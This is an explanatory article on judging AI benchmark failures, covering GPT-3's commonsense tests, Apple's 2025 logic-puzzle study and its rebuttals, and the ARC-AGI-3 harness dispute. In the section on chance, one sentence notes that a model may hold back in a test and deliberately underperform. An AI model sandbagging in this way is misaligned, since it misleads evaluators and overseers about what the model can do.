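# User Error Versus Capability Limits in AI Evaluations

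## What a low benchmark score can mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers, companies and regulators use benchmarks to compare AI systems and judge what they can do. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of right answers. Fodor (2025) points out in *Line Goes Up?* that a high score means little unless it is a good estimate of how a system will do on similar tasks outside the test.

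When a system scores low on a benchmark, its makers or experienced users often reply that the tester prompted it badly, chose the wrong settings or tested it in a way nobody uses it. Critics answer that the failure shows what the system cannot do. Either side can be right, and the score alone is not enough to tell which, because it depends on how the system was tested as well as on what the system can do.

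### What goes into a score

Most of the systems in these disputes are large language models, networks trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text, one word fragment (a "token") at a time. "Model" here means the trained network alone. A model does nothing until software gives it input. In a test, that software is the harness, which presents the task, supplies tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and controls what information carries over between steps. The setup is everything the tester chooses around the model, including the harness, the wording of the prompt, the required answer format, and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may produce.

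A product such as ChatGPT is a model sold with an interface, default settings, search and safeguards. Suppose a model can supply a recipe for a poison, but the company's filter stops every such recipe from reaching the public. If one tester examined the model and another examined the product, they would report opposite results about "the same AI" without either having made a mistake.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, using better prompts, worked examples, tools, a larger token budget, or further training. Under-elicitation means the tester has done too little of this, so the model scores lower than it could.

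A score is the joint result of the model, the setup, the user, the test items and the grading, and a failure can come from any of them. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that comes from the model. In a short puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, was right in nearly all of 60 trials with some numbers and wrong nearly every time with others, and this pattern held under three kinds of prompt. Models in the study also solved control problems that used the same family relations and the same arithmetic, so neither the wording nor the arithmetic explains the failures.

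Setup can distort a score just as much. Fodor cites a study in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice test changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points. Users can also cause errors by asking ambiguous questions. Someone who asks for the population of Georgia, meaning the American state, may get a correct figure for the country. Other low scores come from item faults, which are defects in the test itself. Fodor reports an analysis that found 30% of the labels in a Google dataset of emotions to be wrong, so a model that identifies the emotion correctly on those items is marked wrong. Some puzzles in published tests have had no solution.

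A low benchmark score can reflect strict grading. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) describes a test in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model first released in 2020, had to continue a story about a diner who has cold tomato soup, no spoon and the idea of drinking from a napkin. GPT-3 wrote that the soup spilled on the diner's clothes, and advised asking the waiter for a spoon or, if there were none, a fork or a straw. The two graders thought this was fine except for the fork, and marked it a failure. More lenient graders would have passed it.

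Chance can affect a score because most models choose their words partly at random. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander gave GPT-3 a story about grape juice in a glass of cranberry juice and got a clearly correct continuation. Davis and Marcus ran the same story on that year's improved version and got a continuation they marked as flawed. A model may also hold back in a test, giving worse answers than it could.

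These causes can be hard to tell apart. A tester who finds that the order of the options matters can treat it as a nuisance of the setup and average over several orders. Fodor counts it against the models, arguing that a system that had learned the structure of the problem would not depend on such things. The two views differ on what "being able to" answer the question involves, a subject with an older literature.

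### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim", and one who gets lost in a sentence with many nested clauses knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. An English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin, however, lacks the knowledge. These examples come from *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, in which the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) took the distinction from the study of people and animals and applied it to machines.

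Psychologists test whether a failure reflects a missing ability by ruling out other explanations. Babies who drop their toys may not understand gravity, or may only have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed infants objects that rested on a surface and objects that floated unsupported. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, which showed that they had some grasp of gravity. Similarly, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be due to the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the failure remained when he did not need to speak, it became reasonable to conclude that the ability was missing.

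Firestone finds both outcomes among machines. Image classifiers, which have to pick from a fixed list of labels, had labelled patterns of visual noise as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict, which weakens the case that the machine sees in an alien way. By contrast, Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and poor eyesight did not explain the gap between them, which Firestone accepts as a deep difference.

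The fullest treatment of the distinction between performance and competence in language models is *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, by the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024). They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They object that psychologists use the distinction to explain both failures despite competence and successes without it, while people who study language models use it almost only to explain successes away. They call the habit of treating every failure as proof of inability "auxiliary oversight". It is one form of anthropocentric bias, their term for holding models to human standards without a good reason.

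A model can score low on a benchmark even when it has the ability being tested. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar: asking it which of two sentences is better English, and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The probabilities often gave the better result, because the model did not also have to judge the grammar explicitly. Lampinen revisited a study in which people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Muennighoff and colleagues raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions by letting a model produce more text before answering. Memorised answers can also interfere, inside the network,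 with a general method the model has already learned.

The weak point here is the phrase "ideal conditions". Webb and colleagues had found that language models match people on letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, performance fell, and they concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled version requires counting, which models do poorly without a tool for running code. It is unclear whether counting is an obstacle to the analogy or part of it. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is merely auxiliary if the failure arises in parts of the system that do not contribute to its successes. This rule is sensible, but applying it directly requires looking inside the network, which most testers cannot do. Without that access, someone determined to defend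 a model can call any failed step auxiliary.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that if linguists forgive people's slips, it may be reasonable to forgive some of the slips models make. But if people's competence is closer to their actual performance than linguists have assumed, the errors of both should count, under matched conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point, now uncontroversial, that neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether a model has a capacity.

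Practitioners tend to assume that a model can do a task if it does it reliably in some setup. On one philosophical analysis, this standard is too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer a request for the sum of 23 and 34 without adding anything. The analysis adapts an old theory of human ability, which holds that a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Under the adapted definition, a model has a capability if there is some setup in which, over a range of cases, it succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. This can be tested by varying the input. Changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The definition rules out trick prompts, but it still requires only "some setup" in which the model meets the condition, and this part of the definition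 was central to a dispute over GPT-3.

### The GPT-3 exchange of 2020

GPT-3 users typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it, so the quality of the result depended heavily on how the text began. It also depended on a few settings, especially "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. The independent writer Gwern Branwen experimented with the model at length in the summer of 2020. Gwern's page *GPT 3* describes using the model as writing prompts that teach it what one wants. On 17 July, Gwern (2020) posted a reminder to other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." (Sampling means having the model produce text.) Gwern added that most of the times GPT-3 had seemed to fail, some other prompt and settings had eventually worked, and "the failure was mine".

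Five weeks later, MIT Technology Review published the best-known list of failures, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of such systems, wrote it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist there. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. In one, a thirsty person with a cold drinks cranberry juice containing a teaspoon of grape juice, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the table's owner cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

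The article answers the defence that Gwern had already made. It concedes that one can often reword a problem until GPT-3 gets it right, and does so with the grape juice problem. Given a long introduction and a choice between "dangerous mixture" and "safe mixture", GPT-3 picked the safe one, though a random guess would have been right half the time. The article objects that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, and takes this as a sign that GPT-3 has learned how words go together but nothing about the world.

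The evidence behind the article was weaker than its tone suggested. To their credit, Marcus and Davis published all of it in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), which lists 157 tests. They ran most of them at two settings: temperature 0, at which the software always takes the most probable continuation, and a more random setting that Summers-Stay preferred. They count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and call these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the stories to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled well. The grape juice story failed at both settings, but at least two of the failures in the magazine were successes at the other setting. GPT-3 continued the table story by sawing a door at temperature 0, but sensibly suggested taking the table apart at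 Summers-Stay's setting. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the magazine printed a continuation that strayed to a cremation association, while the one at temperature 0 was good.

So Gwern's remark fits part of the record, but a reworded prompt that fixes one failure can cause others. Davis tested a prompt meant to fix another weakness of GPT-3, its readiness to answer nonsense questions. The prompt allowed the model to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense and "I don't know" when it had no answer. The model then gave the first reply to some meaningful questions and the second to many quite easy ones. Anyone who cites an answer from a reworded prompt should also run that prompt on the questions the model answered correctly with the old one.

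### How far the asymmetry holds

The logic of Gwern's maxim is reasonable if "the model can do it" means that the model does it in at least one setup. One good example then proves the claim, while a failure in one setup leaves open whether another would succeed. The argument therefore holds against a critic who has tried only one prompt at one setting. GPT-3's sawn-door answer did not show that the model was unable to get a table through a doorway, because the same prompt succeeded at another temperature.

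Successes need some care to interpret, since they can come from luck or from memory of a test that was in the training data. Failures are harder to interpret, because there is no end to the prompts one might try. If every failure showed only that the tester had not yet found the right prompt, no set of results could count against a claim that a model can do something, and "GPT-3 can do this" would no longer tell anyone what to expect of it. The problem is worse if elicitation includes further training. Nezhurina and colleagues took a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that scored zero on the puzzle about Alice's brother and trained it on puzzles of that kind, after which it did well on all the variations. It is more natural to say that they taught the model to solve these puzzles than that they brought out a hidden ability.

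A claim that a model can't do something should specify the setup and how much effort went into getting the model to do it. "GPT-3 cannot reason about drinks" is too broad to defend. "GPT-3, asked to continue this story at either of two settings, treats grape juice as a poison" is true, and someone else can check it. The study of Alice's brother supports its narrower claim with named models, three kinds of prompt, at least 30 trials for each combination, and control problems that rule out the obvious alternative explanations for failure. Nim Chimpsky received the same kind of treatment. Anyone who still thinks the models could do the puzzle can propose a further prompt or budget that would bring out the ability, then test it.

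A statement about a low score should also name the model's version. Marcus published a set of failures by GPT-2. The LessWrong post *is gpt 3 capable of reasoning* ran the same examples on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and found that the newer model handled them well.

How much effort to allow for prompting depends on the purpose of the test, so two evaluators can rightly draw different conclusions from the same failures. A company about to release a system to customers needs to know how it handles the prompts they write. The objection in MIT Technology Review is decisive here, because customers can't use an ability that appears only under a wording nobody could have guessed. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon should heed Gwern's warning instead, and has to assume a patient adversary who will try hundreds of wordings.

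### Two calculations

Part of the effort is simply the number of questions and the number of tries, and here arithmetic sets limits on what anyone may conclude. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the questions are a random sample of those one cares about, the standard error of the score, the usual measure of how far it would vary from one such sample to another, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049,

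or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 50% to 70%. A rival model that scores 66% on another hundred such questions may be no better. More questions would narrow the interval, but they would do nothing about a bad prompt or a faulty answer key, which push the score in one direction however long the test.

The GPT-3 stories show how easily people forget this. Davis and Marcus ran 80 of them on the improved 2022 model and counted 50% successes, against 45% in 2020, which they call a slight improvement. If the two sets were random samples (they were not, so this is rough), the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, and the figures would be compatible with a large improvement or with none. Alexander had rerun only six of the stories that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and got four right answers, one questionable and one wrong.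 As Davis and Marcus point out, a test made up of old failures can detect improvement but not decline. It also tends to show improvement where there is none, because some of the old failures were bad luck.

The other calculation concerns a model that fails every try. Suppose it fails 25 independent tries, and let p be its true success rate. The probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.11. A common shortcut, three divided by the number of tries, gives 0.12. The 25 failures therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above roughly 12%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all 25 tries about 7% of the time. Whether a one-in-ten success rate matters depends again on the use. It is very poor for medical advice, but a programmer who can check each answer automatically and make 50 attempts would almost certainly get a working one. Lowering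 the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

This assumes that the tries are independent, and with language models they may not be. A commenter in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* observed that at temperature 0 GPT-3 would return the same wrong answer every time, even where a different sampling method would nearly always have found the right one. Twenty-five runs like that count as one try. To get 25 independent tries, a tester has to let the output vary and also change the wording of the prompt. The bound then applies to the family of wordings the tester drew from.

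## Logic puzzles that reasoning models failed: Apple's 2025 study and its critics

In June 2025, a paper from Apple set off a dispute about reasoning models, much like the one over GPT-3. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working at length, in what are called thinking tokens, before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave these models logic puzzles and found that accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. They concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. Critics replied that the test was badly designed.

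The models came out around the start of 2025, and their scores are out of date because later models have solved puzzles they failed. But readers can still check much of what each side claimed, using arithmetic and the results of later experiments.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because questions from the usual mathematics tests may have leaked into the models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. With puzzles, researchers can add one piece at a time without changing the rules, and they can use a program to check every move.

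In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping has n red and n blue checkers in a row with a gap between the colours. The player must swap the two colours by sliding checkers into the gap or jumping them over a single checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player must rearrange stacked blocks into a new arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack.

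The study mainly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which allowed a comparison of answers with and without thinking. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The models had no tools and had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

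On the smallest puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy was near zero either way; in the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around 8 disks. With only 25 answers per size, the accuracy estimate for any one size is imprecise. But the same drop appeared in all four puzzles and persisted at larger sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

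The models used more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew larger. Oddly, they began to use fewer close to the point where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly far from the token limit. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, dated 10 June 2025), objected that the answers did not fit the output limit, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the same models could write a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had it write the text as a joke, and The Decoder reported that the result was full of errors.

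Many readers took the satire seriously. Lawsen ruefully discovered that it was "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit", as quoted in Kellogg's (2025) *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*. Shin (2025) presented it to a machine-learning journal club as research from Anthropic and later published a correction, adding that the satire had worked because it expressed concerns many researchers shared. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke" because of its origin, but it contained a sound objection.

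### Did the answers fit the output limit?

The shortest solution of the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The solver must move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one.

Opus and Lawsen argued that the models ran out of room. They assumed that an answer repeats the whole list of moves at every step, which takes about 5(2ⁿ − 1)² tokens, and calculated that the largest puzzle to fit into 64,000 tokens has 7 or 8 disks. That is just where accuracy collapsed. But the formula gives about 80,600 tokens for 7 disks, so on their own assumption the limit would be 6. The assumption is also wrong, because the final answer had to contain the list only once, with each move written as a short triple such as [1, 0, 2]. At an assumed 10 tokens a move, the sums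 come out quite differently. (The last column belongs to a different explanation, discussed below.)

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 10 a move | Chance of a flawless run, at a 0.1% error rate per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The full list of moves fits into 64,000 tokens for puzzles of up to 12 disks. The objection is therefore correct for larger puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them from their results. But it cannot by itself explain the failures at 8 disks. Although the prompt asked for a complete list whenever a model tried out a solution in its working, there was room for about 25 such lists at 8 disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles within the limit.

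Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move came early, typically around move 40 of the 255 that 8 disks require. A model that had merely run out of room would have made correct moves until it stopped. But Opus and Lawsen cite a Twitter user's replication in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long", and a better prompt might well have changed that. Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, similarly interpreted the shrinking effort as a sensible reluctance to write out thousands of moves by hand. This explanation is plausible for 15 disks, which require 32,767 moves, but less so for 8.

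Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, a Spanish group, tested the explanation directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, giving it the current position and asking for only the next few moves, so no answer came near the output limit. They ran 10 trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks on. When two copies of the model took turns in a dialogue, they ran into trouble at 4 disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal. The sample was small, and ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%. Still, performance collapsed at about the same size as in Apple's study, even though the model was different and had enough room to answer.

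### Small errors over many moves

Long answers can also fail because each extra move adds another chance of error. If each move has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999 raised to the number of moves, as shown in the last column of the table. That chance falls from 77% at 8 disks to 2% at 12, even though the model is equally accurate on each move.

This could account for a collapse at 12 disks, but a collapse at 8 would require a much higher error rate. A first error near move 40 suggests a rate of about 1 in 40, or 2.5%, and at that rate a flawless run of 255 moves would almost never happen. But the same rate would spoil more than half of all runs with 5 disks, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly every time, so no single error rate fits both sizes. Claude's first errors are also inconsistent at larger sizes. It made more than 100 correct moves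 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, which removes that randomness. The model still collapsed, and in two of the puzzles it did so sooner. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can also make errors without it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more careful version of the error explanation. They too found that independent errors fit the data badly. In their account, small errors arise in attention, the mechanism by which the network picks out the relevant earlier tokens. These errors are correlated, so they build up over a long task until they push the model into a wrong token. The predicted accuracy depends on the length of the task, c, and on two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: a noise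 rate r, and the number q of directions in which the output could plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, their formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If a model completes 127 moves correctly 99% of the time, then by this formula it would complete 255 moves 68% of the time, 511 moves 25% of the time and 1,023 moves 7% of the time. If errors were independent, the figures would be 98%, 96% and 92%. A steep collapse can therefore come from errors that were already present on the shorter tasks but were too rare to do much harm.

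Raju and Netrapalli's Hanoi experiment varied the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle at 10 disks. The prompt asked for only the first c moves and supplied a simple rule for choosing each one. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, close to the predicted curve, and they attribute this to accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The fit alone is modest evidence, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can match many declining curves, and this one did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. The experiment's design is more persuasive, since the supplied rule left the models little to work out.

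### River crossings with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. The first version of Apple's study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that a two-person boat can take at most three pairs across, a three-person boat at most five, and a four-person boat any number.

This is plainly a fault in the test item, because every possible answer counted as a failure. Opus and Lawsen complained that the models lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible. The grading would have marked such an answer wrong, but they cite no model that gave one.

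Shojaee and colleagues now report only puzzles with up to five pairs. They explain, somewhat evasively, that larger groups need a four-person boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They also reply that the main finding survives, because the models mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution, and could go wrong as early as move 4. They are right about this, since impossible puzzles at six pairs cannot have caused failures at three.

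Not every reasoning model of the time failed at three pairs, however. When the Spanish group gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, 10 times each, the model had little difficulty with those for a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs. With a three-person boat, it struggled with four pairs and struggled most with five, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. A boat that size lets one pair stay aboard and ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so that no actor is ever separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they all follow the same pattern. The number of pairs and the number of moves are therefore poor guides to difficulty, and Shojaee and colleagues caution against comparing different puzzles on that basis.

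### Asking for a program instead

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though they concede in a footnote that they ran too few trials for good statistics. Chan made the same point about programs and asked why anyone should judge a model without the code interpreter that products like ChatGPT provide.

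Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to study reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are so common that the models have probably seen them in training. They compare the critics to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand because software can do them. The comparison is fair, because reciting a textbook program is weak evidence that a model can work out a new one. They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. This argument is less convincing, because a good programmer would probably also slip somewhere in 32,767 moves done by hand but would still write correct code.

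Part of the disagreement was about what the test was for. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, cared only about whether the models had useful applications, and found them more interesting when combined with tools. Marcus replied that some usefulness did not excuse claims that human-level AI was imminent. A test without tools helps show what a model can do alone, but reveals little about the usefulness that interested Willison.

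Supplying the method tests more directly whether a model lacks it or fails to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues did this for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and in both, performance collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They took this as evidence that the models have trouble following steps, not just finding them. The Tower of Hanoi result is informative because the prompt contained the standard recursive procedure. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence because the prompt contained a search procedure that tries possible moves and backs up after dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

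In *LEAD* (2026), Pushkin and Abbé, whose affiliations include Apple, supplied a strategy for Checker Jumping with a rule for choosing each move. They then compared several ways of running the models and found that asking for one move at a time, in a fresh prompt that showed only the current position, generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. In Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got any given move wrong in at most 8% of tries. A tester can correct such errors by asking several times and taking the most common answer. Pushkin and Abbé credit Meyerson and colleagues with using this approach in 2025 to complete a million-step version of the puzzle without an error.

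Checker Jumping was harder to fix. Most moves were almost always right, but on the larger boards a few were wrong more than half the time, so a majority vote would confirm the mistake. These errors happened because the model would drop or add a checker in a long row of the same colour when writing out the new position. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, a change to the setup rather than the model, might help.

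Their own remedy was to have the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and to combine predictions made from neighbouring positions. With this harness, o4-mini solved puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves, in 76% of runs. The newer GPT-5.2 solved puzzles with 17 a side, which take 323 moves, in 80%. Apple's study had reported collapse at 4 a side, or 24 moves. The two studies' results measure different things, because here the prompt supplied the strategy and the harness tracked the position. But the harness results show how much of the task these models could perform once they no longer had to find the method and carry it out in one long answer.

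### How 2026 models do

Newer models get further without such help, though unevenly. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's four, at rising levels of difficulty. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed largely reliable throughout, while the other models, among them Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed. In the Tower of Hanoi, most models collapsed at the fourth level, and only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past it. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest in Checker Jumping, but no model coped with the highest levels. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on tasks from Blocks World, the remaining Apple puzzle. Its thinking tokens grew in proportion to the complexity of the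 plan, without the drop in effort that Apple had observed.

Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really understood the method would get worse gradually as puzzles grow, so they treat a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. Their own mathematics undermines this argument, because they estimate the chance of success as the accuracy per move raised to the number of moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, that estimate falls abruptly as the puzzle grows, even if accuracy per move stays the same.

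They also kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles grew. They had chosen it to avoid cutting off answers at the lower levels, and they recorded a "collapse" whenever a model failed to produce a complete, readable answer within it. The collapses at higher levels may therefore include answers that ran out of room, which was the original complaint against Apple. To separate those from reasoning failures, a tester would have to raise the budget as the puzzles grew and report the move at which each answer first went wrong.

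## ARC-AGI-3: the dispute over what a model may remember between moves

Unlike Apple's puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of computer games released in March 2026, doesn't tell the player the rules. Much of the argument about Apple's puzzles was over how much room a model had to write out its answer, whereas the argument about ARC-AGI-3 is over whether a model may still see its reasoning from one move when it makes the next. In September 2026, one model scored 62.7% when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning and 99.9% when it could.

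### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to measure the gap between AI and human intelligence, describes the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn the player may press one of up to five keys, undo the last move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little use, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

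The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, with h/a capped at 1.15. A model that needs twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25%. ARC Prize stops any model that has used five times the human number, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a model finishes the first level at the human pace, takes twice as long over the second, and then gets stuck. It scores

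(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) / 15 = 10%.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them.

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all of the games, which is true in a weak sense. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept the games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among those who finished that level, so people who gave up do not lower the baseline. A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get.

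ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private games. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

### The case for a minimal harness

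ARC Prize ran every model through the same simple harness, with no tools and a prompt of a few sentences. The prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should win. It ended with the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence and feared that scores from a cleverer harness would reflect the intelligence of its builder instead. To illustrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves. It also hired researchers to build legitimate harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the whole public set. In one game outside those three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with the minimal harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its own history. In another, it scored 0.0% with both. ARC Prize concluded that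 gains from special harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games.

That conclusion fits the example badly. The researchers had built for three other games, so the 97.1% is itself a gain on an unfamiliar game. It also shows that 0.0% was not the most Opus 4.6 could score there. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper identifies the likely obstacle in a passage on the work at Duke. Each frame of a game is so large that a simple rolling window of past frames soon uses up the text a model can take in at once. ARC Prize's own harness used a rolling window.

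### What OpenAI found in the logs

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, up from GPT-5.5's 0.4%. The result still puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, reports from a review of Sol's attempts that the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

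They traced this to two features of ARC Prize's harness. The harness kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief accompanying notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the window holds at most about 42 frames. In one of ARC Prize's recordings, a model was still on the second level at move 227, by which point the harness would have dropped everything the model had seen on the first level.

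Bigio and Sanders replaced both features with settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model can read it on later turns. Compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long, so the model continues from the summary instead of losing the oldest part outright. Developers can turn on both settings through the Responses API, OpenAI's current interface for software that calls its models.

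On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. The drop in tokens supports the diagnosis, because the count would have risen if the new settings had helped merely by letting the model think more. Sol thought less before each move because it no longer had to reinterpret the game. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scores about 48%.

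OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so its figures don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction. The 38.3% covers only the public games. Sol's official 7.8% comes from different games, and the corresponding score on the public games is 13.3%.

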